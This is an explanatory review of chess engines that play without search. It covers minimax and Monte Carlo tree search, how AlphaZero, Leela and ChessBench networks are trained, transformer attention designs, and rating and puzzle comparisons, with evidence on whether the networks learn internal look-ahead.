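# Searchless neural chess play and evidence of learned internal look-ahead

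## What does it mean to play chess without search?

For decades, the strongest chess engines, or programs that choose chess moves, have used search. An engine generates the possible moves for both sides, follows them many turns deep, evaluates the resulting positions and picks the move that leads to the best one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, worked this way, as does Stockfish, the open-source engine that many people consider the strongest today.

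In searchless play, a neural network receives a position and returns a preference among moves or an estimate of who is winning, and the program plays on that output alone. The network is a mathematical function with millions of parameters adjusted by training. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) report in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that networks of this kind now reach the level of human masters. They avoid the word "grandmaster" because they think it claims more than the evidence supports. Such a network may be strong because it holds an enormous stock of patterns, or because training has produced a calculation inside it that works through future moves. A precise definition of search helps to tell these explanations apart.

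### How an engine searches

Suppose it is White's turn in an invented position. White's rook can capture a pawn, but it also guards White's back row, where the king has no escape square. White has three sensible moves. A ply is one move by one player, so White's move is ply 1 and Black's reply is ply 2. The values below are also invented and are measured in pawns, with positive numbers favoring White.

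| White's move (ply 1) | Value at once | Value after each Black reply (ply 2) | Value passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes pawn | +1.0 | Knight retreats: +1.2. Rook to White's back row, checkmate: −100 | −100 |
| Pawn advances, giving the king an escape square | 0.0 | Black defends the loose pawn: +0.1. Black attacks a knight: +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Knight retreats | −0.2 | Black defends the loose pawn: −0.3. Black trades rooks: 0.0 | −0.3 |

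A program that stops after one ply takes the pawn, because that move has the highest immediate value, +1.0. A program that searches one ply deeper finds that Black can reply with checkmate. Black moves at ply 2 and will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the program scores each White move by the lowest value among its replies. It then advances the pawn, because that move has the highest of the three scores, +0.1. This alternation between lowest and highest values is called minimax search, and real engines repeat it over many plies.

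Search is difficult because the number of move sequences grows rapidly with depth. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of roughly 30 legal moves per position, which means about 900 sequences for two plies, 810,000 for four and 729 million for six. Engines cope by skipping branches. With alpha-beta pruning, once the program in the example has +0.1 from the pawn advance and has found the mating reply to the capture, it can ignore every other reply to the capture, since none of them can rescue that move.

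*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish as an alpha-beta search with many further shortcuts. The engine evaluated positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. This sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine first played out any pending captures and checks. Stockfish has since changed its evaluation. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes the current engine as a search guided by a small neural network, so an engine can contain a network and still depend heavily on search.

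### Monte Carlo tree search

Silver and colleagues also introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that grows its tree in a different way, by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). A neural network guides the growth. For any position it supplies a policy, meaning a probability for each legal move, and a value, meaning an estimate of the game's result. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out its version of the search. Each round starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest

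Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value found below the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier rounds that went through it, and "total visits" is the number of rounds that went through any move in that position. The weight c grows slowly as visits accumulate. When the walk reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search then carries the result back up the path and averages it into Q at each step, flipping the sign at every ply because a good result for one player is bad for the other. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

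For example, suppose c is 1 and 100 rounds have passed through a position. A move with probability 0.5 and 60 visits gets a bonus of about 0.08, while a move with probability 0.1 and only 4 visits gets 0.20. The search will try the second move next unless its average value is lower than the first move's by more than about 0.12. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains in its account of AlphaZero that the policy controls the breadth of the tree and the value estimate controls its depth.

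Averaging also reduces the effect of a network's evaluation errors, which tend to cancel over many positions. Minimax can instead carry the single worst error up to the decision. Silver and colleagues suggest that MCTS may therefore combine well with a neural network. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and they say it compensated by using its network to focus the search on the most promising lines.

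### What happens inside the network

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The network has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass takes the same amount of computation for an obvious recapture as for a long combination. A search, by contrast, can go on for as long as the clock allows.

A single pass yields both policy and value because a shared network body turns the position into an internal representation that feeds two small output stages, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability. In Leela, it first scores every pairing of a source square with a target square. The program then removes the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Leela's value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, whereas AlphaZero's gave one number for the expected result. Both heads learn from games that an engine played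 with search.

The body of recent Leela networks is a transformer, the design also used in language models. AlphaZero and older Leela networks used convolutions, in which each square exchanges information only with its neighbors at each step. Information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1, the opposite corner, as Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out, even though a bishop can cross the same diagonal in one move.

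In a transformer, information can move from any square to any other within one layer. The Leela network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of 768 numbers, called a residual stream, for each of the 64 squares. Each layer takes the streams as input and adds to them, first through attention heads, which move information between squares, and then through a step that processes each square separately.

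For each square (the query), an attention head computes a weight for each of the 64 squares (the keys), and these weights add up to 1. The head collects information from the keys in proportion to their weights and writes it into the query's stream. With 64 queries and 64 keys, a head has 4,096 weights in each position. The network has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, or 360 in all, so it computes about 1.5 million weights per forward pass.

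Many of these heads have patterns that a chess player would recognize. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that most heads in a larger network of the same family follow the movement of a particular piece, for instance by linking each square to those a knight's move away. One head always attended to the opponent's queen. Such a pattern doesn't establish what the head contributes to the choice of move, but the layout lets an experimenter alter the activations for a single square at a single layer and see whether the chosen move changes.

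### Four ways to pick a move

The simplest way to use a network is policy play, which means running one forward pass and making the move with the highest probability. The surrounding program needs only enough chess logic to discard illegal moves.

Another option is to estimate the value of each legal move separately. Ruoss and colleagues trained their main network to take a position and a candidate move, written as text such as "e2e4", and return the expected winning percentage after that move. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the best estimate, so a position with about 30 legal moves takes about 30 forward passes.

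One-ply value play takes about the same amount of computation, but the network receives different input. The program makes each legal move on its own board and gives the network the resulting position to evaluate. Because it is then the opponent's turn, the program picks the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent. The count of 30 is only an average. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) assumes 20 legal moves, which it calls conservative, and so estimates 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per decision for policy play and 152 billion for one-ply value play with the same network.

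Full search has no natural stopping point. AlphaZero ran 800 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) for each move of its training games. It can examine 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million a minute.

Whether one-ply value play counts as "searchless" is debatable. It generates future positions from the rules, evaluates them and chooses the best, as the one-ply program did in the example with the rook. Monroe and Chalmers say that such a player is "emulating a search of depth 1". However, the program never examines a reply. If its evaluation only counted pieces, it would take the pawn and allow mate, so a strong one-ply player must rely on its network to account for the mating reply when evaluating the position.

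Having the network assign a value to each legal move is a less clear case of search, because nothing outside the network constructs the next position. Miłosz and colleagues nonetheless describe the main player of Ruoss and colleagues as a one-ply lookup over the positions that legal moves lead to. They also count some programs as nearly searchless even though those programs run a fixed, shallow exploration of a few lines. The label therefore covers different amounts of outside help, and a claim about searchless strength means little unless one knows which method produced it. Playing from the policy output avoids this ambiguity, and Jenner and colleagues analyzed that output.

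### Heuristic, look-ahead and internal search

A network that explores no tree outside itself might still do something similar within a forward pass. Three terms describe the possibilities.

A heuristic is a rule or learned pattern that rates a move from features of the current position. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could favor them by recognizing their geometry, without representing what happens next.

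Look-ahead means using a representation of specific future moves to choose the present one. In one position from the same paper, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where Black has to take it with a pawn. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network uses look-ahead here if it represents the rook's move to h4 and prefers the knight move partly for that reason.

Internal search is look-ahead that also compares several lines of play and selects among them. If White could also win a pawn in that position with a queen check, a network doing internal search would represent both the mating line and the queen check line, rate where each one leads, and choose the knight move because its line ends better. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along one line and left comparison between lines as an open question. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*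 (Cruz, 2025) addressed that question.

The move alone doesn't show whether the network looked ahead or recognized a pattern. A network might put the knight on g6 because similar sacrifices near an exposed king won in thousands of training games. Researchers also disagree about when recognizing a rich enough pattern counts as look-ahead.

### Ratings and puzzles

Two measures of skill recur in this research. The first is the Elo rating, which predicts results from rating differences. If two players have ratings A and B, the expected score of the player rated A is

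E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players expect 0.50. A lead of 100 points raises that to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76 and a lead of 400 to 0.91. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the constant e in place of 10, which would make a 400-point lead worth only 0.73.) Monroe and colleagues give a typical range of about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans.

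The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of players that produced it. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, a free chess site, and 2299 in a tournament among engines. Both ratings describe the same network, although a 596-point gap between two players in one pool would predict a score of 97 percent for the higher-rated player.

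Puzzles are the other measure, and most experiments on the internals of these networks also use them. Lichess publishes millions of puzzles, generated automatically from human games. Each starts from a position in which one move is clearly best and comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In the knight example, the variation is three plies long: knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues call these plies the 1st, 2nd and 3rd "moves", so their "3rd move" is White's second turn.

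Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the player finds every one of its own moves in the line. Under this rule, a player that is right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 86 percent of puzzles that require three moves. The 10,000 puzzles they assembled have ratings from 399 to 2867. These ratings are based on how often people solve each puzzle, so they measure difficulty for humans, which may not match the number of plies an engine would have to search.

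## How is a network trained to choose good moves without searching?

To train a searchless network, developers first use an engine to search a huge number of positions. The network then learns to predict the results from the position alone. This is called amortized planning because developers run the search only once, for training, and afterwards the network can play any number of games with one or a few dozen forward passes per move.

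There are two main ways to get the search results. AlphaZero produces them itself, using a search guided by the network it is training, so the search improves as the network does. Ruoss and colleagues instead used an existing engine, Stockfish 16, to label positions from human games.

### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero with random parameters and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Training then repeats four steps.

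1. The program plays a game against itself, with 800 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) for every move. Each legal move's share of the visits becomes its search probability, π. The program draws its move at random from these probabilities. It also adds noise to the network's own probabilities at the start of each search, so that neglected moves get some visits.
2. When the game ends, every position in it receives the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
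3. The training program adjusts the network's parameters to bring its move probabilities p closer to π and its value estimate v closer to z.
4. The next games use the new parameters immediately.

The quantity that step 3 reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference trains the value head. The sum over the moves a is a cross-entropy that trains the policy head, and it is smallest when p equals π. The term with c discourages large parameters θ.

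In the earlier position, where a rook can capture a pawn but must guard the back row, the network might give the capture a probability of 0.60, the pawn advance 0.30 and the knight retreat 0.10. The search soon finds the mating reply to the capture, and after 800 rounds the three moves have 40, 720 and 40 visits, so π is 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The policy part of the loss is 1.22 with the network's current probabilities and would fall to 0.39 if they matched π exactly. One update closes only a little of that gap. After many such examples, though, the network will rate the capture low before any search begins, and the search can use its 800 rounds on less obvious problems.

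The loop only works if the search picks better moves than the network would on its own. It usually does, but *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy when the search leaves some legal moves unvisited. The paper's replacement algorithms matched the best existing results in chess and did significantly better when the search ran for only a few rounds.

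Most of the computation goes into searching. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks.

For this reason Leela's developers often reuse old games. Haque et al. (2021) describe two families of Leela networks. "T" networks learn from self-play, as AlphaZero does, while "J" networks learn from the T networks' game records and are stronger. Monroe and Chalmers also used stored games to train their largest model, which has 243 million parameters. The 500 million games, of roughly 200 positions each, came from a run in which a smaller transformer had searched 600 positions per move. In early tests, switching to stored games did not reduce quality.

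Monroe and colleagues also used stored games, keeping only those from after the run's strength had leveled off. Their new network was stronger than the one that had guided the search. They found that games generated with convolutional networks and with transformers produced new networks of nearly identical strength, and concluded that the strength of the search matters much more than the kind of network guiding it.

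### ChessBench: learning from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues built the ChessBench dataset from 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023. They extracted the positions and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. Stockfish 16 then evaluated each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, producing 15.3 billion action values. Each action value estimates how good a move is in a given position. The evaluations would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on a single machine. The human games supplied only the positions, so the labels do not depend on which moves people chose.

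Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues converted them into winning percentages with a formula from Lichess:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A move that leaves the player one pawn ahead has an evaluation of 100 centipawns. The exponent is then −0.368, the exponential is 0.692, and the winning percentage is 100/1.692, or 59.1.

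Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 points wide. A winning percentage of 59.1 falls into the 76th bin, which runs from 58.6 to 59.4. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and its estimate of the winning percentage is the average over the bins, weighted by those probabilities.

If the label were only "bin 76", training would penalize a guess of bin 77 as much as a guess of bin 5. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues spread each label over neighboring bins with a bell curve, a method called HL-Gauss. The curve's standard deviation is three-quarters of a bin. (They report it as about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be correct for 16 bins, not 128.) In the example, bin 76 gets about 49 percent of the label, bin 77 28 percent and bin 75 18 percent.

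These labels don't distinguish faster forced mates from slower ones. Stockfish reports forced mates as a number of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues set them all to 100 percent, so mate in three and mate in five get the same label. Their player sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. To fix this, they let Stockfish choose among the five best moves whenever all five scored above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, so the player isn't entirely searchless in completely won positions.

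Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to predict three things, one of which was action values. In the table, s is the position, a is a move, z is a bin, q is the smoothed label and P is the network's output.

| Target | What the network receives | Loss for one example | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | Position and a candidate move | −Σ q(z) log P(z; s, a) | The move with the highest expected winning percentage |
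| State value | Position | −Σ q(z) log P(z; s) | The move after which the opponent's expected winning percentage is lowest |
| Best move (behavioral cloning) | Position | −log P(a*; s), where a* is Stockfish's top move | The legal move with the highest probability |

### Which choices matter

To compare the targets, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks of nine million parameters on labels from one million games. They tested the networks on puzzles, on how often they picked Stockfish's top move, and in tournaments among the three players. The tournament ratings are relative to the best-move player, whose rating was set to 0.

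| Target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's top move | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The network trained on action values plays better than the other two because it has more training data. Each position has one state value and one best move but about 30 action values, so a million games gave 1.6 billion action values and only about 55 million of each other label. When all three networks were trained on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks performed equally well.

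Best-move training came last in both comparisons, and even with the same number of examples it stayed some 250 points behind the other two. Ruoss and colleagues think the label carries too little information because it omits how good the other moves were. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, though they didn't test it. If they are right, the result is only weak evidence against policy heads in general. AlphaZero's policy head is trained on visit counts, which form a full distribution, so a move that the search nearly chose still gets a large share of the probability.

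Larger networks do better only with enough training data. When trained on 10,000 games, networks with seven million parameters or more overfitted, meaning they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 or a million games, the overfitting disappeared and larger networks did better. The largest network, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, went through the full dataset about 2.7 times without overfitting.

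Depth matters here because a network that calculated ahead step by step would need layers to do it in. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7, 40.5, 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent of the puzzles, respectively. The researchers interpreted this as improvement that levels off around 16 layers. The result is weak evidence for internal calculation, because the drop from two layers to four doesn't fit a smooth trend and extra layers also help a network build complicated patterns out of simple ones.

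The choice of training positions had a surprisingly large effect. Puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent when common openings appeared as often as they do in real games, presumably because the network trained repeatedly on the same few positions. Giving Stockfish half a second per move to label positions, instead of 50 milliseconds, made almost no difference to puzzle accuracy (83.3 percent against 84.0). A network of this size therefore seems to be limited by how much it can learn rather than by the quality of the labels.

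*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a searchless transformer that other researchers trained in the same way using a newer engine, Stockfish 17.

### How Leela's transformers represent the board

Ruoss and colleagues feed their network a position as 77 characters of text: 64 for the squares and 13 for the side to move, castling rights and similar details. Leela's transformers use 64 tokens, or input units, one for each square. In the version that Monroe and Chalmers describe, each token starts as 112 numbers. Most record which of the 12 kinds of piece stood on the square in the current position and the seven before it. The rest cover castling, repetitions and the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. The program always turns the board toward the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn to play White and Black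 separately.

The policy head follows the same layout. It computes two vectors from the final activations on each square, a source vector for moves that leave the square and a target vector for moves that land there. The score of a move from g1 to f3 is the dot product of g1's source vector and f3's target vector. The scores for all pairs of squares form a 64-by-64 grid, which covers every move except promotions. For those, the head adds a separate adjustment for each piece the pawn can become. AlphaZero's convolutional network represented moves less directly, by assigning each square 73 possible moves defined by direction, distance and any promotion, for 4,672 outputs in all.

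Everything the network has computed about a move must therefore reach two particular squares by the last layer. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues looked for traces of future moves on the squares those moves involve.

### Attention that fits the chessboard

Attention on its own takes no account of where squares are. It compares the content of two tokens, and without further help a rook on a1 relates to a8 no differently than to b3. Designers therefore add position information. One way is to add a bias to the score between square i and square j:

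score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d + bias(i, j)

Here d is the length of the vectors. In text or images, the most useful information tends to be nearby, but a chess player often needs to connect opposite corners of the board. Monroe and colleagues argue that the ChessBench network does this badly because its rotary position encoding treats the tokens as a line and weakens attention between opposite corners the most. However, Ruoss and colleagues report using learned position encodings, which have no such built-in decay, so this criticism may not apply.

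Researchers have compared several schemes on small networks. Absolute encoding adds a learned vector to each square's token. Relative bias adds a learned number to the score, shared by all pairs of squares with the same horizontal and vertical displacement. Monroe and Chalmers chose a scheme from earlier work on language by Shaw and colleagues. It is more expressive because it learns separate vectors for every pair of squares, and these vectors alter the queries, the keys and the information that passes between the squares.

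In all of these schemes the position information stays the same whatever is on the board. Leela's developers wanted it to change, since a long diagonal matters in an open position and hardly at all when pawns block it. Their solution, called smolgen, works as follows in the version that Leela Chess Zero describes:

1. Reduce each square's representation to 32 numbers and join them into one list of 2,048.
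2. Compress that list into 256 numbers that summarize the whole position.
3. From the summary, compute another 256 numbers for each attention head.
4. Multiply these by a table shared across the whole network, which gives 4,096 biases per head, one for each pair of squares.

Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), the central feature of Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer, follows the same steps. They describe the shared table as a set of templates that the network mixes differently in each position.

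The two sets of ablations used different networks and test positions, so their results can be meaningfully compared only within each paper. Policy accuracy is the share of positions in which the network's top move matches the search's top move.

| Paper | Position encoding | Parameters | Policy accuracy | Relative rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe and Chalmers | Absolute | about 6M | 57.4% | – |
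| Monroe and Chalmers | Relative bias | about 6M | 58.2% | – |
| Monroe and Chalmers | Shaw | about 6M | 59.3% | – |
| Monroe and colleagues | Absolute | 3.7M | 56.6% | 0 |
| Monroe and colleagues | Relative bias | 3.7M | 57.5% | +40 |
| Monroe and colleagues | GAB | 4.0M | 58.5% | +83 |
| Monroe and colleagues | GAB, smaller network | 2.5M | 57.0% | −4 |

Monroe and Chalmers estimate that doubling a network of this size adds only about 1.5 points of policy accuracy, so the 1.8-point gap between absolute encoding and the Shaw scheme is larger than the estimated gain from doubling. The smaller GAB network matches the absolute-encoding network with about two-thirds of the parameters. Neither paper tests the Shaw scheme against GAB.

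Leela's switch to transformers improved its play mainly once the attention suited chess. Its first transformer, BT1, had about half as many parameters as the best convolutional network and was only 13 Elo points stronger when both played from the policy alone. The next one, BT2, added smolgen and more attention heads. It had even fewer parameters than BT1 but was 123 points stronger than the convolutional network.

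GAB and the content comparison in ordinary attention also seem to play different roles. In an example from Monroe and colleagues with a white rook on c1, the content comparison favors important pieces anywhere on the board, GAB favors squares a rook's move away, and together they single out a pinned black knight on c5. Across 30,000 positions, they found that GAB's pattern for a given square changed little from one position to another (an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.23 for the content comparison), but within a position it differed almost completely from square to square.

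Patterns that look like the rules of chess can still be approximations. The Leela Chess Zero developers describe a head in BT4, a later network, that finds enemy pieces able to move to a given square. In one position it wrongly included a knight on d4 among the pieces that could reach f6. The developers guess that the head combines two rough conditions: the piece is of a type that can reach the square from somewhere, and it stands a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. The knight on d4 met both conditions because a different knight and a bishop really could reach f6, and d4 is on a diagonal with f6.

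### The network called T82

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network called T82 (in full, T82-768x15x24h). Its developers trained it by supervised learning on MCTS records from an earlier model's self-play. T82 did not train through self-play itself.

T82 uses attention, although Ruoss and colleagues, who used it for comparison, mistakenly describe it as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks. The "24h" in its name stands for 24 attention heads, and Jenner and colleagues switched off individual attention weights when they ran it. The mistake was probably an honest one. Ruoss and colleagues note that details of the architecture were unavailable at the time, and Leela Chess Zero's website lists the numbers 768 and 15 under "Filters" and "Blocks", which are terms for convolutional networks.

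T82 uses smolgen. For each square, it also receives a list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so part of the geometry of chess is built into its input. The original network takes in the past seven positions as well as the current one, which makes it awkward to move a single piece and see what happens. Before their experiments, Jenner and colleagues therefore trained it a little further until it gave the same answers without that history, and it lost no strength. Some later work, including *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), uses the larger BT4 instead.

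### What amortized planning implies

Both routes train a network on the results of search without showing it the search itself. A ChessBench label is a single number for a move. AlphaZero's visit counts show how often the search tried each move in the current position, but not the replies it examined. The loss depends only on whether the output is right, so the network can use any computation that produces the right output.

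A simple endgame shows how different such computations can be. White has a pawn on a4 and a king too far away to help, Black has a king on f4, and it is Black's turn. To determine whether Black can stop the pawn, a search would play out the race and find that Black captures the newly promoted queen on a8 at ply 9. Chess players use a shortcut. They imagine a square with corners on a4, a8, e8 and e4, and if the king can step into it, he catches the pawn. A network trained on labels from a search would learn the right answer in such positions, and it could reach that answer by either method.

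Ruoss and colleagues lean toward a stronger reading, concluding that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation can be distilled into a transformer. Their reason is that nearly every game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data, so the network can't be looking up stored answers. But it could still be relying on general patterns like the imaginary square, which also work in new positions.

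Their test with Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, suggests that the network learned patterns rather than a search procedure. The rating of their nine-million-parameter player against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. Stockfish's search procedure doesn't depend on a familiar starting position, so a faithful copy of it should have lost less strength. The drop isn't decisive, though, because a network could have learned to look ahead and then misjudged the unfamiliar positions it reached.

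Imitating a search also has a practical drawback. *Beyond Search-Imitation* points out that the training games come from a player that searches, while the network plays without searching, makes different mistakes and so reaches different positions. It may have had little practice in the positions that its own errors create. The paper proposes training a searchless network further on its own games, with the result of the game as the reward.

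A single forward pass can't repeat the search behind its training data. Each of AlphaZero's 800 rounds of search can require a full run of the network, and T82 has only 15 layers. Anything the network calculates internally must be far shorter or more selective than that search. But training could well produce a short calculation if representing a reply or two helps the network predict which move the search will choose.

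## How strong are networks that play without search?

One of the first measurements came from Go. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, rated the full program at 5,185 and its network playing without search at 3,055. On the same scale, the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui two years earlier was rated 3,144. The network alone was therefore almost as strong as a searching program that had beaten a professional, but it would hardly ever have won a game against the full AlphaGo Zero.

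The broadest comparison in chess is a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held among eleven players. Each pair played 400 games from standard openings, for a total of 22,000. The Leela network was T82. The researchers fixed the rating scale by setting their largest network to 2299, its rating against other programs on Lichess.

| Player | How it picks a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
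|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network alone | Policy, one forward pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, network alone | One-ply value play | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 rounds of MCTS | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, network alone | Policy, one forward pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, network alone | One-ply value play | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 400 rounds of MCTS | 2858 | 99.6% |
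| ChessBench, 9M parameters | Action value of each legal move | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench, 136M | Action value of each legal move | 2259 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench, 270M | Action value of each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds of search per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds of search per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The ratings have margins of 15 to 25 points either way, so the 270M network and Leela's policy are tied. Leela's one-ply value player is clearly ahead of both.

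Leela with search is 566 points above its own policy. By the Elo formula, its expected score against the policy is

1 / (1 + 10^(−566/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.038) ≈ 0.96

or about 96 points from 100 games. For AlphaZero the gap is 693 points and the expected score 98 percent. One-ply value play recovers only part of this, 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero.

A better network can make up for a lot of search, though. Leela's one-ply player is only 52 points behind AlphaZero with 400 rounds of search. The 270M network, however, is 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data. That version would score about 91 percent against it.

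### What a little search adds

The ChessBench tournament tested search at a single setting, while *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) varied the amount of search. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style network with only 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, then played it against Stockfish 13, which had a fixed limit on the positions it could examine. The ratings come from a published calibration of those limits, so they aren't comparable with the ratings above.

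| Rounds of search per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | +798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | +469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | +189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | +137 |

The first 100 rounds raise the rating as much as the next 99,900 combined. Each rating is based on 100 games and has a margin of error of roughly 50 points, which is small compared with the early gains.

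The early gains may arise partly because a good policy that picks the wrong move often ranks the correct one close behind. Miłosz and colleagues found that in 71 percent of the puzzles a released Leela network failed, the correct move was the network's second choice. A search starts with the moves the network rates highest, so it would reach such a move almost at once.

Avoiding search doesn't always save time. On Ruoss and colleagues' hardware, Leela took 4 milliseconds per move with its policy, 117 with one-ply value play and 116 with 400 rounds of search. The search was 440 points stronger than one-ply value play, though the two took about the same time. The one-ply player was slow because the researchers evaluated its legal moves one after another, whereas the search presumably sent positions to the network in batches.

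### Newer networks

Two later papers tested Leela-style transformers against the 270M network, again with its rating fixed at 2299. In the first, Monroe and Chalmers played 1,000 games between each of their players and the 270M network. In the second, Monroe and colleagues ran a new tournament with 200 games per pair. The table takes the CF-6M and CF-240M rows from the first paper and the rest from the second.

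| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Arithmetic operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-6M, policy | 2105 | 65.3% | 0.2 billion |
| CF-240M, policy | 2347 | 93.5% | 12.8 billion |
| CF-240M, one-ply value | 2385 | 97.6% | 256 billion |
| Leela-CNN (convolutional), policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela-CNN, one-ply value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Leela-CF (transformer), policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
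| Leela-CF, one-ply value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| ChessBench 270M | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

Leela-CF's policy is rated 75 points above the 270M network, which gives it an expected score of 61 percent against that network, and it needs about 1/56 of the arithmetic. Each rating in this tournament has a margin of error of about 36 points, so the lead in efficiency is much more certain than the lead in strength. Leela-CF's one-ply player has the highest rating of any player without tree search in these comparisons.

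Monroe and Chalmers also list AlphaZero, with 1620 for its policy and 1853 for its value head. They took these figures from an earlier version of the ChessBench paper, and the final version has 1777 and 1992. Their claim that a network with six million parameters beats AlphaZero's policy holds with either policy figure.

The Leela Chess Zero project's own measurements are consistent with this. The project rated the policy of BT4, its largest transformer at the time, 270 points above that of its best convolutional network. Leela-CF and Leela-CNN, which are about the same sizes as those two networks, are 278 points apart.

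Progress since then has been slow. In April 2026 the project announced that it had tried several ways of putting BT4 back into the self-play training loop, and that each only returned the network to its previous strength (*Lc0 Status Update*, reposted on a German computer-chess forum by Jung, 2026). This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because a failed storage server had also interrupted training since January. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network specifically for searchless play. After about two thousand training steps, it solved 94.9 percent of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9 percent, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly.

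Larger gains have come in the full engine, which searches. Monroe and colleagues ran 2,000-game matches at three time limits between two copies of the Leela engine, one using Leela-CF and the other Leela-CNN. The copy with Leela-CF was stronger by 112, 111 and 105 points. In a similar test, Stockfish gained about 46 points between versions 16 and 17, after 14 months of work. Leela engines with Chessformer networks also finished ahead of Stockfish in three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running online competition. They beat Stockfish in the final of a knockout cup and placed above it in two Swiss tournaments.

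None of this raises the searchless record, but it does suggest that a better network adds less strength when search is used. The two networks are 278 points apart on policy alone and only about 110 apart with search, which can correct many of the weaker network's errors before a move is played. The two scales come from different sets of opponents, so the gaps aren't exactly comparable.

### Puzzles and games measure different things

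In the ChessBench tournament, Leela's policy and the 270M network were equally strong, but the policy solved 88.6 percent of the puzzles and the 270M network solved 95.4 percent. The mismatch is larger for the CF-6M network, which has a rating about 100 points above the ChessBench 9M network in the same paper but solves 65 percent of the puzzles, compared with 86 percent for the 9M network.

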